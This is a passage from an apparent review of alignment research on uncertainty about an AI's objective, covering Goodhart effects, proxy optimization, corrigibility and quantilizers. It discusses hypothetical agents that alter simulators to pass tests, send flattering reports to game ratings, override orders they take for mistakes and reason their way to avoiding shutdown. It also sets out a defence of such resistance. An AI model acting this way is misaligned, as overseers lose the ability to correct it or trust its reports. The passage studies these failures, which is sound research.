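Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, describes a robot that can stand on a left square or a right square, with an empty square between them. One possible objective gives a point for each turn on the left, and the other gives a point for each turn on the right. The robot thinks the first is 50.1% likely and has no way to learn more. Its best plan is to go left and stay there forever, even though there is a 49.9% chance that this earns no points.

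Armstrong argues that this is optimal given what the robot knows. If one person wants the robot on the left and another wants it on the right, then before they learn which objective the robot considers more likely, each has an even chance of being favoured. Over 100 turns, a robot that commits fully to one side gives each person about 50 points on average. A robot that divides its time gives each slightly less, because it wastes turns crossing the middle. Both people should therefore agree to the extreme policy in advance, even though one will regret it later.

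If that plan still seems wrong, Armstrong thinks it is because we know things about our real goals that the example leaves out. He lists four conditions under which we shouldn't be too afraid of such behaviour. The agent must average over the candidates instead of pursuing only the likeliest. The true objective must be among the candidates, and its complexity must not lower its probability. The candidates must be on comparable scales. If the true objective has diminishing returns, the agent must take them into account. He considers the second condition the hardest to ensure.

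The scale of each candidate objective matters because the average favours whatever is easiest to increase. If an hour spent on regulars counted for 2 points instead of 1, the shop assistant with linear value would switch all 100 hours to goal B, despite thinking that goal less likely. Moore and colleagues describe a similar problem with adding up utilities, called fanaticism, in which a small group with strong opinions determines the result. Armstrong says that rescaling the candidates removes the problem, although every standard method introduces small distortions.

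To model diminishing returns, he changes the reward so that after n turns on a square, the next turn there earns 1/(log n + 1). This is very close to linear, yet the robot now returns to both squares infinitely often, whatever nonzero probabilities it starts with. In practice, though, a goal that the robot considers unlikely needs much stronger diminishing returns for the robot to pursue it. A robot that is 90% sure of the left square has no reason to visit the right one until the reward for another turn on the left falls below 1/9, which takes about 3,000 turns. If it is 99% sure, it waits about 4 × 10⁴² turns.

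### Plans that serve several goals

An average can favour moderation even when value is linear, if a good enough compromise exists. In another version of Armstrong's example, one square earns 0.7 points a turn under the left objective and 0.5 under the right. Its average is about 0.60, compared with 0.501 for the left square, so the robot goes to the compromise square and stays. But Armstrong also describes a square that earns 1.5 under the left objective and −0.1 under the right. Its average is about 0.70, so the robot chooses it, although doing nothing would score higher under the right objective.

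Armstrong explains the difference by the shape of the Pareto boundary, the set of plans that can't be improved for one objective without making another worse. If the boundary bulges outward, the best plan for the average usually lies somewhere in the middle, and a small error in the probabilities moves it only slightly. If the boundary is flat, a small error can move the best plan from one end to the other, as it did for the shop assistant at 51% and 49%.

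Abram Demski gives another example in the discussion under *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?*. An AI thinks people are equally likely to want paperclips or staples. It could make objects that work as both, but these might need more material. If they need less than twice as much, the AI makes them. If they need more than twice as much, it gambles and turns everything into either paperclips or staples.

A commenter in the same discussion was more optimistic about proxies that share a cause. Suppose the shop assistant doesn't know whether the owner will judge it by sales, reviews or repeat visits. Fake reviews would add 10 points to one measure and nothing to the others, for an average of about 3.3. Better service might add 5 points to all three. The assistant prefers better service, because its uncertainty makes a trick that works on only one measure less attractive. This holds only if real improvement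 is nearly as easy as the tricks. If fake reviews added 20 points, the assistant would choose them instead.

Armstrong's example of the baby and the vases also relies on alternatives that sacrifice little. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), a robot has to reach a flag and loses a point for every turn it takes. Its designers add a penalty of 100 points for running over a baby, so it goes around the baby and crushes some vases. Armstrong proposes that the robot treat the baby as one example of things people value. If it estimates that people value one kind of object in six, at 10 points each, crushing an unfamiliar object loses it 1.7 points on average. Its best route then takes 9 turns and crushes two objects, scoring about −12.3. If it estimates one in three, it takes a longer route and crushes only one object.

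The robot in this example can also learn that its designers are overconfident. They first say that one object in twelve matters, then one in nine, then one in six. Because they have revised the figure upward each time, the robot raises its own estimate straight to one in three. This inference is sensible, but it depends on someone telling the robot about its mistakes, ideally before it crushes anything irreplaceable.

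### If the agent can still learn

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment that the robot in Armstrong's 50.1% example can't learn anything about the true objective. If it could, committing to the most likely objective or to the average would almost always be worse than learning more. Armstrong agreed that treating a learning process as finished when it isn't makes things go wrong.

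Learning the objective can bring a large gain. If the robot could spend one turn finding out which square people want, it would earn about 99 points over 100 turns instead of about 50. The shop assistant with linear value should be willing to give up as many as 40 of its 100 hours to learn which goal the owner has, since 60 hours on the right goal are worth as much as a 60% chance of spending all 100 hours on it. With square-root value, it should be willing to give up as many as 48. So the agent that would otherwise act most extremely also has a strong reason to ask first.

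Demski accepts that an uncertain AI will investigate but doubts that this solves the problem. No AI should spend a galaxy's resources on ever finer details of human preferences. At some point, further investigation takes more resources than its results are worth, or no available evidence can distinguish the remaining hypotheses. The AI then optimizes the average over those hypotheses, and a very capable AI optimizes it very hard.

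Wei Dai raised the opposite worry about Armstrong's proposal. If the uncertainty never goes away, the AI will keep using resources on things that people might value but don't, which could be an enormous waste over the whole future. The AI might also resist people who later worked out what they wanted and tried to change its objective. Armstrong replied that he would accept some waste to avoid the likely disaster of maximizing the wrong thing, especially since he thinks human values have diminishing returns to resources.

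### Demski's objections

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, calls the regressional form of Goodhart's law the easiest to beat: "just use Bayes!" Demski withdrew that claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* His main objection is that a mixture of imperfect objectives is another imperfect objective. The mixture may be closer to the truth than any single candidate, so it may withstand more optimization before it fails, but Demski expects it to fail about as badly in the end.

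The mixture gives the agent a reason to hedge, but Demski thinks it is a weak one. An average lets the agent do something terrible under one hypothesis in return for moderate gains under many others. Suppose ten hypotheses each have a weight of 10%, and every score lies between 0 and 1. A compromise that scores 0.85 under all ten averages 0.85. A plan that scores 1 under nine and 0 under the tenth averages 0.9, so the agent chooses it, even though people get nothing if the tenth hypothesis is true.

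According to Demski, the true objective needs a weight above one half to be sure of any consideration at all. To see why, let its weight be w, and suppose that some plan scores 1 under it. That plan's average is at least w, so the agent will never choose a plan with a lower average. If the chosen plan scores u under the true objective, it can add at most 1 − w from all the others, which means that

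w · u + (1 − w) ≥ w, or u ≥ 2 − 1/w.

If the true objective has a weight of 0.9, the chosen plan is guaranteed to score at least 0.89 on it. At a weight of 0.6 the guaranteed score falls to 0.33, and at 0.5 or below there is no guarantee. These guarantees require all the hypotheses to share a scale with fixed limits. If a plan can score a million on one of the wrong hypotheses, the chosen plan may score poorly on the true objective even at a weight of 0.9.

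In a comment on *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?*, Armstrong replied that the one-half argument holds only if the true objective is roughly linear in resources. If people lose a great deal when some key variable collapses, the agent has a strong reason to prevent the collapse. In the example with ten hypotheses, suppose the plan that neglects the tenth scores −10 under that hypothesis instead of 0. The plan's average drops from 0.9 to −0.1, and the agent chooses the compromise. The agent needs to know how bad neglect would be if the tenth hypothesis were true, but it doesn't need to know which hypothesis is true.

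The reply works well for steep losses and much less well for ordinary diminishing returns. If the value of each goal grows with the square root of the budget the shop assistant spends on it, a goal with a 40% weight gets about 55% of the value it could have had with the whole budget, one with a 10% weight gets about 11%, and one with a 1% weight gets about 1%. The assistant never abandons the true goal completely, but if it considers that goal very unlikely, it spends so little on it that the owner would hardly notice.

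Armstrong therefore prefers something closer to the third objective in his 2018 model. He suggests a soft minimum, which depends mostly on the worst-served features of the world but gives the others some influence. Demski agrees that the argument needs further assumptions but is reluctant to make assumptions about resources.

### Hypotheses that fit the same data

Demski suggested that protection could instead come from overlap among the hypotheses. Those with substantial weight got it by fitting the same evidence about what people want, so they should agree about a lot. It would then be hard for a plan to satisfy most of them while completely failing the true one. He added that this "doesn't seem quite helpful enough".

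One reason averaging can still favour extreme plans is that hypotheses that all fit the owner's past reactions can disagree wildly about unfamiliar plans. They will give similar scores to plans like the ones the owner has already seen, but there are many more unfamiliar plans. Demski expects a powerful optimizer to search among those, because at least one will probably get extremely high scores under most of the hypotheses.

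Suppose the best familiar plan scores 8 under all ten hypotheses, which are equally likely. The agent also considers a million unfamiliar plans, whose scores under each hypothesis follow independent bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The best average among the million will be about 15, so the agent abandons the familiar plan. This is a good bet if the true objective is one of the ten, because the chosen plan is then worth about 15 on average, with roughly a 5% chance of scoring below 0 and a 22% chance of scoring below the familiar plan. If the true objective is not among the ten, and its scores for these plans are unrelated to theirs, the chosen plan is worth 0 on average.

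Demski also mentions the product rule, under which the agent would never let a plan's score under one plausible hypothesis fall to zero to raise its scores under the others. In the example with ten hypotheses, the agent would choose the compromise. But the rule could also exclude a plan because it scored zero under a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million, so the agent's choice would depend heavily on where the designers set the zero point.

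### A theorem about fixed objectives

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that makes Demski's worry about mixtures more precise. They consider a very capable agent whose designers give it a fixed objective that scores outcomes. Under their conditions, unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want, the agent does worse than one that acts at random. Random behaviour is fairly safe because causing a catastrophe takes skill.

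Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards fewer outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts part of the grid down, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. The designers could forbid both tricks once they had thought of them, but they couldn't list every such trick in advance. The agent also needs to know which other outcomes are safe if its first choice is impossible. They estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

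The theorem also applies to averages over possible objectives. Its proof starts with an objective that gives each outcome its expected true value based on the information the designers supplied, as a correct Bayesian average would. The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them, and the authors think the amount of information needed would still be prohibitive.

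An agent with a correct average could do worse than one acting at random because the designers fix the average before the agent learns how its environment works. In the model, ordinary behaviour usually leads to good outcomes, so if an outcome follows from ordinary behaviour, that is evidence that people would like it. The agent's objective leaves out this evidence. An agent that used it could always fall back on ordinary behaviour, and would expect to do at least as well as a random one.

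This supports Armstrong's view that the agent must use everything relevant, and Shah's that it matters whether the agent is still learning. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent update its objective as it works, from the designers' feedback, their answers to its questions and the environment. They leave open when that would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. For an agent that can't update its objective, they prove that a suitable penalty for moving away from default behaviour can make even very little information about people's wishes useful.

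## What happens when the model of uncertainty is wrong?

Uncertainty about the objective protects people only if the agent is uncertain about the right things. Its designers have to choose which objectives it considers, how likely it takes each one to be, and how it infers what people want from their behaviour. A mistake in any of these can make the agent confident in a harmful plan. The agent is unlikely to notice the mistake, because it would check the plan against the same mistaken beliefs.

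### A feature that every hypothesis omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose proxy objective covers only some of the things people care about. Its example is a recommendation system whose designers want advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, varied content and a healthy community. The true value is the sum of these four amounts, and because resources are limited, their squares can't add up to more than 100.

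Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 3 each, and variety and community health at 6 each, for a total of 18. Variety and community health are hard to measure, so the proxy is revenue plus engagement. Raising the proxy helps at first, and the total reaches its maximum of 20 when all four amounts are 5. But the system keeps shifting resources because the proxy can still go up. If no amount can fall below zero, it ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1.

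Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, and get a higher score, so it would not have finished optimizing.

The same argument applies to an agent with many hypotheses if all of them omit the same attribute. Averaging scores that leave out community health produces a score that also leaves it out. Choosing by the worst case doesn't help, because the agent can spread the resources taken from community health over all the attributes its hypotheses do count, which raises its score under every hypothesis. The agent will therefore reduce community health to nothing even if it is very unsure how much people value revenue compared with engagement.

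A second theorem gives conditions under which the true value falls below any given level. It requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction be either impossible or undesirable, a condition called compactness, and that at least one omitted attribute be able to fall very low. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons.

One is that a floor under the omitted attribute can save people from harm. In the paper's example, people care about happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero. The true value is x + y, and resources allow only states where

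2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best state has happiness and beauty each at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to a state with happiness at about 4.25 and no beauty. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each, although compactness holds in both cases. Compactness also rules out any true objective with a limit on how bad things can get, even though proxies can fail for those objectives too.

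Neth proposes two replacement conditions, Minimal Balance and Actual Balance. Minimal Balance holds if every best achievable state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. When it holds, an agent that maximizes the proxy misses the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. When it holds, optimizing the proxy eventually does more harm than leaving things alone. In the example, Actual Balance holds for the world that started with 3 of each and fails for the one that started with 2.

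Actual Balance is plausible for the shop. The owner has some goodwill among regular customers, and losing all of it would probably leave the shop worse off than it is now, whatever its sales. The condition also requires only that people can rank states as better or worse, not that they can score them numerically. But these results, like the theorems they correct, concern where optimization ends up, not how long the decline takes, and a proxy may do a lot of good before then.

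### Changing the proxy or stopping early

Designers can add an imposed limit instead of relying only on the agent's one set of hypotheses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot holds constant every attribute the proxy omits, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that this limit is hard to apply when the set of attributes is large and unknown.

The human can also replace the proxy at regular intervals. An attribute's sensitivity is the value people get from a little more of it, divided by the resources needed to provide it. At the start of the recommendation example, revenue and engagement have twice the sensitivity of variety and community health, because there is half as much of them. If each new proxy covers the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot keeps the rest constant, the process converges on the best achievable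 state.

Neth doubts that anyone could do this. Different proxies need different attributes, so the designers would have to measure all of them. They would also have to measure sensitivity, which means measuring the true value. If they could do both, they would hardly need a proxy. Using several proxies helps somewhat, but they can still leave out something that nobody knows how to measure.

A less demanding plan, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to have the AI optimize the best available proxy and stop it when things get worse. The designers then need only a rough sense of whether the true value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to get. Harm may appear years after the decisions that caused it, and an economic downturn or a rival's sabotage can make a useful proxy look harmful. The AI also has to let people stop it, though Neth thinks ensuring this is arguably easier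 than finding the right proxy for every situation.

Timing matters, as a worst case from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows. If the robot may destroy any amount of an attribute that the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain in the proxy, the human's safest move is to switch the robot off before it acts. To get a better result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

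### An agent that is too sure

An agent can also include the true objective among its hypotheses but give it too little probability. Suppose the shop assistant's email campaign is again worth +10 to the owner if it is good and −10 if it is bad. The campaign has a 60% chance of being good, but the assistant believes the chance is 99%. The assistant knows that the owner gives the wrong answer 2% of the time.

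| Option | Value as the assistant calculates it | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Send the emails at once | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| Ask the owner first | 9.7 | 5.8 |

The assistant sends the emails without asking because it calculates that asking would lose 0.1 points. Not asking actually loses 3.8 points. The assistant is right about the owner and applies the usual rule for deferring, but it wrongly estimates its own error rate at 1%.

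Slightly lower confidence would have prevented this, because at 97% the assistant would have asked. An error of a few percentage points therefore matters near the top of the scale, where telling a 1% risk from a 3% risk takes a great deal of experience.

### Orders that look like mistakes

An agent with poor beliefs needs a model of how people's orders reflect their preferences before it can learn better beliefs from them, and that model can also be wrong.

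In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that decides in each round whether to follow a person's order. The robot treats orders as evidence about what the person wants, and allows for the person making mistakes. If its model is right, the best policy never does worse on average than blind obedience, and it does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

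In the simulations, each round offered 10 possible actions, and the person's preferences depended on 10 features. Some robots had the wrong list of features. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the correct list, and it still eventually did better than a blindly obedient robot. A robot with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than a blindly obedient one.

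Suppose the shop assistant can offer a small, medium or large discount and assumes that the value to the owner either rises or falls steadily as the discount grows. Under either hypothesis, the medium discount is never the best choice. If the owner orders it because a larger one would annoy customers who paid full price last week, none of the assistant's hypotheses explains the order, so the assistant treats it as a mistake and overrides it. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that such a robot follows an order only if at least one of its hypotheses makes that order optimal.

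If a robot acts on the single set of preferences that best fits a person's orders, a wrong estimate of how often the person makes mistakes does not change its actions. The estimate scales all the inferred preferences by the same factor, so the ranking of actions stays the same. The theoretically optimal robot combines the orders with a prior, so a wrong estimate can change what it does. The simpler robot also follows the person's first order whenever any other robot that infers preferences from orders would.

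The guarantee of obedience seems to conflict with the finding by Benavoli and colleagues that a robot must represent its uncertainty to stay under supervision. But the guarantee covers only the first order the robot receives and assumes a simple pattern of human error. People also make systematic mistakes, such as agreeing to things late at night that they regret in the morning. A robot that models these mistakes as random noise can draw the wrong conclusions no matter how much it observes.

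Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one had it come first. With a good model, the answer should nearly always be yes. If it often isn't, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and about as well when none were.

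### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an error that this test misses. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original assistance game.) Suppose the shop assistant's software records "cancel the campaign" and "delay the campaign by an hour" as the same action. The owner cancels every time, and the assistant passes the test by predicting this perfectly. Once it is free to act alone, it chooses what it takes to be the same action, but delays the campaign every time. The test checks whether the model predicts what people do, and a model can pass because it fails to distinguish two very different actions.

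Carey's main example shows how a single wrong character can remove an AI's reason to shut down. A robot can follow a risky plan or take a safe alternative worth 1. The plan is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which, so the plan is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, and that robot believes the plan is worth either 2 or 54. It is uncertain about θ and learns about it from the human, but nothing it could learn would change its choice, because both values are above 1. It also ignores an order to shut down, because it values being off at 0, which is less than either value it assigns to the plan.

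In 5% of cases, the faulty robot faces θ = 1. These cases lower the average result by 2.5 points. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% can add at most 1.9, and the human would do better without any robot. The theorems about deference don't apply here, because they assume that the robot has correct beliefs about the human's reward.

The human does better if the robot always shuts down on command, whatever it believes. The human first orders the safe alternative, then orders a shutdown if the robot starts on the plan anyway. This scores 1 point with nine robots out of ten and nothing with the tenth, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid situations where the command works if it can. Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes even a robot without the fault switch itself off instead of working. A reward equal to what the robot would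 otherwise expect removes this incentive, but then the slightest benefit from avoiding the shutdown button makes the robot avoid it.

Even with a correct model, an AI is guaranteed to respect shutdown requests only under demanding conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an AI in an assistance game respects these requests if it knows all the information behind them, it can bring about its own shutdown, and the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

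Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or turn it off. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions a debate over whether an AI's uncertainty about its reward is a feature, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a bug, as Carey suggests. Thorstad argues for a narrower standard that applies only in specified circumstances. It allows an AI to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe. Carey's faulty robot would fail even this standard in the cases that matter most, because it expects to gain 54 from a plan that actually loses 50.

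Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small piece of code that engineers can verify, and should work even if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all contain errors. Designers would still have to specify this code correctly, as with any imposed limit, but they would have much less to specify than in a complete model of human preferences.

### What learning can't correct

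A bug like Carey's is an accident, and more careful programming might prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument in Arbital concerns a gap that can remain in a program without bugs, and that becomes more dangerous as the AI learns. It uses three quantities:

- V is what people truly value.
- T is the formal target that the designers told the AI to learn, in the hope that it matches V.
- U is the AI's current estimate of T.

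The total error in the AI's estimate is then

U − V = (U − T) + (T − V).

Evidence shrinks the first bracket, since a smarter and better-informed AI estimates T more accurately. It doesn't change the second, because the designers fixed T when they wrote the learning procedure. But the AI's caution comes only from the first bracket, from not yet knowing what T requires.

In Arbital's example, the designers define human values in terms of human brains. A young AI knows little about brains, so it treats what people say as useful evidence and listens when someone tells it not to kill the cat. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and resolves all its uncertainty about human values as the designers defined them. Under that definition, the best outcome is feeding people heroin, because that is what their brains want most. People shout at it to stop, but it no longer learns anything new about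 those values from what people say.

The same thing could happen with a shop assistant that uses much less technology. Suppose T is the owner's satisfaction rating at the end of each day. The assistant is safer at first, because it can't yet tell what earns a high rating and so asks before doing anything unusual. After a year, it predicts the ratings almost perfectly and has found that cheerful reports raise them more than good business does. If the owner complains about a misleading report, the assistant has already allowed for the complaint in its forecast.

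The designers hoped that the AI would be uncertain about T, the objective it is trying to learn, wherever its estimate of T was a poor guide to V, what they actually value. A powerful search will find plans for which this fails. For some of these plans, the AI underestimates its uncertainty about T. For others, it knows T precisely, but T itself is a poor guide to V. Plans of this second kind become more common as the AI learns more about T.

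### Fully updated deference

The same gap underlies the earlier objection about the AI that wanted paperclips in people's favourite colour. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates the reasoning with an AI that considers three possible objectives equally likely, with no outcome nearly optimal for all three. It starts to pursue the first, then sees its programmers reach for the off switch. It concludes that the first objective is wrong and that the second and third are now equally likely.

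Some invented numbers show how the AI might decide. Suppose it scores 100 if it fully pursues the right objective and 0 if it pursues the wrong one. A compromise between the two remaining objectives scores 40 whichever one is right. If the AI shuts down, the programmers, who know which objective is right, score 60 by pursuing it themselves.

| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Pursue the second or third objective | 50 |
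| Compromise | 40 |
| Shut down | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which objective is right, then pursue it | up to 100 |

If the AI did not have the option to resist shutdown and study people, it would shut down, even though it is better than people at pursuing any given objective. People's only advantage is that they know the objective, and the AI expects to learn it by studying them. Even if the study reduced the value of resisting by 30 points, resisting would still be worth 70. Because the AI can foresee that it will learn the objective, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

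If the designers made the objective impossible to learn from observation, the AI would have no reason to defer to people. It was willing to shut down only because it believed that people's behaviour depends on the true objective. If their behaviour reveals nothing about that objective, someone reaching for the switch gives the AI no evidence that it should shut down.

Researchers who favour assistance games reply that resisting may be right. If one of the three objectives is the true one and the AI's beliefs are sound, people get up to 100 if it stays on and only 60 if they switch it off. If the true objective is not among the three, the AI's resistance is harmful, but the cause is the incomplete hypothesis set. They conclude that the objection adds nothing to the familiar problem of misspecification, and that those who raise it want a rational agent to keep believing that people know better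 after it has learned everything they could teach it.

According to Arbital, designers with a reliable procedure for learning V could simply run it, but as of 2017 every formal proposal had quickly failed. People want an off switch in case the learning procedure is wrong, but an AI with a wrong procedure would resist both being switched off and having the procedure replaced.

The reply therefore works as a defence of assistance games but not as a reason to rely on them as a backup. Some supporters hope that research on human preferences will keep pace with AI, so that the learning procedure is always good enough for the systems in use at the time. An AI that still has a lot to learn from people may be safe to work with for a long time, but someone has to know when it stops being safe.

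Yudkowsky would like an AI that doubts its own learning procedure, so that it takes a shutdown attempt as a sign that even its fully informed conclusions would be worse than people's. Nobody knows how to build one. It seems that an AI would treat evidence that its conclusions are wrong like any other evidence, updating its conclusions and then trusting the new ones.

### Realizability and calibration

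Bayesian learning has strong guarantees if at least one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true, an assumption called realizability. *Embedded Agency* explains why this assumption is unrealistic for an agent that is part of the world it is trying to understand. The agent is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete description of the world, let alone of every way the world might be.

Without realizability, beliefs may never settle. Suppose the owner has a 50% chance of approving each of the assistant's proposals, but the assistant considers only two hypotheses, 40% and 60%. Each approval multiplies the odds of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and each refusal divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 proposals, approvals could easily outnumber refusals by 32, or the reverse. The assistant would then give odds of about 430,000 to 1 in favour of one false hypothesis. Enough later answers of the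 opposite kind could make it just as certain of the other.

An agent whose model of uncertainty is wrong still has some protection against bad predictions. If it gives a hypothesis a starting probability of one in 1,000, its predictions can never be worse than that hypothesis's by more than about 10 bits in total, however long it runs. But this applies only to predictions of what the agent will observe. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* that its estimates of hidden quantities can still be bad. People's true objective is one of these quantities, so an agent can predict every rating its owner gives and still be wrong about what the owner wants.

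In *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?*, Demski suggests asking for calibration as well. An agent is calibrated if nobody could improve its estimates by adjusting them up or down according to their size. If plans that it rates at 10 turn out to be worth 6 on average, it is not calibrated. A Bayesian agent may never correct such an error. Suppose the overconfident shop assistant considers only two hypotheses, that 99% of campaigns are good or that 99.9% are, and then 40 of its first 100 campaigns go badly. Bayes' rule makes it practically certain that the figure is 99%, because that is the less wrong of the two. It still doesn't ask the owner. A method that adjusted its estimates to match its record would put the figure near 60%, and the assistant would start asking.

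Calibration handles ordinary overestimates well, because an agent that has often seen an estimate turn out too high stops trusting it. Demski does not expect calibration to handle extreme plans. The agent has hardly any record of those, and the first one may do irreversible damage.

Armstrong replied in the comments that his approach makes the truth realizable by definition. He starts with a procedure that constructs a person's preferences from evidence about them, and defines the result as the right objective. The set of possible objectives then has to include every result the procedure could produce. Demski was only partly persuaded, and doubted that people have an exact utility function. In Yudkowsky's terms, Armstrong's definition puts T among the hypotheses, but the procedure could still produce something that people would hate.

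### Goodhart's law one level up

The *AISC team report* distinguishes an ideal belief from an estimated one. The ideal belief uses everything the agent knows about how its proxy differs from the true objective, and maximizing expected value under it is the best possible policy. A real agent has only an estimate of this belief, because good priors are hard to write and exact updating takes too much computation. When the agent maximizes expected value under the estimate, it is again optimizing an approximation of what it should maximize, so Goodhart's law applies to the estimate as it did to the original proxy.

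One example divides actions into safe ones, whose proxy scores are close to their true values, and unsafe ones, whose scores are nearly meaningless. An agent with the ideal belief can tell them apart and ignore the high scores of unsafe actions. An agent with a flawed belief mistakes some unsafe actions for safe ones and is likely to choose them because of their high scores.

The agent could add another layer, a probability distribution over the ways its beliefs might be wrong, but that distribution would also be an estimate. The team suspects that extra layers don't help, because the first estimate should already have contained everything the agent knew. If another layer improves the estimate, the agent made the first one poorly. Real systems often make poor first estimates, so another layer may still be useful.

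A better model of the errors can also greatly reduce the harm without removing it. Suppose an agent compares a million plans whose true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If its scores have independent bell-curve errors of the same size, the top-scoring plan will be worth about 34 less than its score on average. If better modelling cuts the errors to a standard deviation of 2, the shortfall is only about 2. The team hopes for a reduction like this, but the calculation assumes that the remaining errors, which the agent failed to model, also follow a bell curve.

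### Would a broader prior help?

If the agent is too sure, or lacks the right hypothesis, its designers could give it more hypotheses and spread the probability more widely. Simulations by Milli and colleagues support this, since extra features did far less harm than missing ones. Learning need not take much longer either. If each answer from the owner rules out half the hypotheses, ten questions are enough to find the right one among 1,000, and twenty are enough for a million. But real answers are less informative, and the computation grows much faster than the number of questions. Carey calls Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values intractable, so designers would have to use shortcuts, which could contain errors.

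A broad prior doesn't by itself make an agent cautious. Suppose refitting the shop would be worth 15 points but would change 200 details that nobody has mentioned to the assistant, such as the colour of the shelves and the typeface on the receipts. If the assistant sees a 1% chance that changing any given detail would lose 10 points, the expected loss is 20, so it refuses to refit the shop. If it thinks a gain of 10 is just as likely, the expected gains and losses cancel, and it goes ahead as though the details didn't matter. Under a worst-case rule, it would assume a loss of 2,000 and turn down almost any plan. Its decision therefore depends on what the designers assumed about unfamiliar changes, which they knew least about.

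Arbital describes what might happen if designers made the prior as conservative as possible. If no evidence could resolve its uncertainty, the AI learns nothing when someone shouts at it to stop. If it is also risk-averse enough never to underestimate a danger, it may never act. Programmers who need it to do something useful would be tempted to turn off the risk aversion in situations that seem safe. In those situations the AI would be an ordinary maximizer again, and its search would find any plan that meets the programmers' definition of "safe" without being safe.

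## Can an imposed limit be derived from uncertainty?

An imposed limit can follow from uncertainty about the objective if the designers know roughly how large the proxy's errors are but not which actions they affect. An agent that plans for the worst arrangement of those errors limits its own optimization by a definite amount. In the simplest case, it behaves exactly like a quantilizer.

### A quantilizer as a worst-case choice

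Suppose the shop assistant's designers believe that its proxy U is usually about right. Across ordinary plans, drawn from the base distribution D, they expect the gap between U and the true value V to average at most k points:

Σ D(a) · |U(a) − V(a)| ≤ k.

They don't know which plans have the errors, so they imagine an opponent who sees the probability Q(a) that the assistant gives to each plan and then arranges the errors, within this limit, to do the most harm.

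The opponent never makes a plan better than its score, because that would use up part of the limit to help the assistant. Every error is therefore a hidden cost. Adding one point of hidden cost to plan a uses up D(a) of the limit and lowers the assistant's average result by Q(a). As in Taylor's original proof, the worst case puts all the error on the plan whose probability the assistant has raised most. If the assistant has raised it by a factor of t, its guaranteed value is

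Σ Q(a) · U(a) − k · t.

For any given t, the quantilizer again scores highest, so the best choice is always some quantilizer. The derivation also determines q, which designers otherwise have to guess. The assistant picks the q that maximizes the average score of the top q fraction, minus k/q. If no q guarantees more than zero, it does nothing.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100.

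| Average error k | Best q | Average score of the plans it keeps | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1% | 99.5 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 95 | 90 |
| 2 | 20% | 90 | 80 |
| 12.5 | 50% | 75 | 50 |

A maximizer does very badly against this opponent. With k at 0.5, the opponent can put an error of 500 points on the one plan the maximizer always chooses, which leaves the maximizer with −400. *When to use quantilization* similarly interprets the original theorems about quantilizers as giving the best available lower bound on true value, and credits the argument to the researcher Vanessa Kosoy.

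### Why the agent randomizes

An agent that maximizes expected value never needs to randomize. The expected value of choosing at random is an average of the expected values of the possible actions, so it can't be higher than that of the best action.

Planning for an opponent is different because the opponent decides where to put the error based on how likely the assistant is to choose each plan. The opponent puts all the error on one plan if the assistant always runs it, but if the assistant chooses at random among 100 plans, the opponent has to divide the error among them or leave most of them free of error.

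With k at 0.5, the opponent can do no better than lower the true value of every plan that scores above 90 to 90, which uses up the whole limit. The top 100 plans are then equally good and no other plan is better, so the assistant can't get more than 90. Quantilizing guarantees it at least 90 on average.

The guarantee holds only if the opponent places the errors before the assistant draws a plan. The opponent may know the assistant's probabilities, but an opponent who saw the draw could ruin whichever plan came up, and randomizing would achieve nothing.

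### A KL penalty as an opponent

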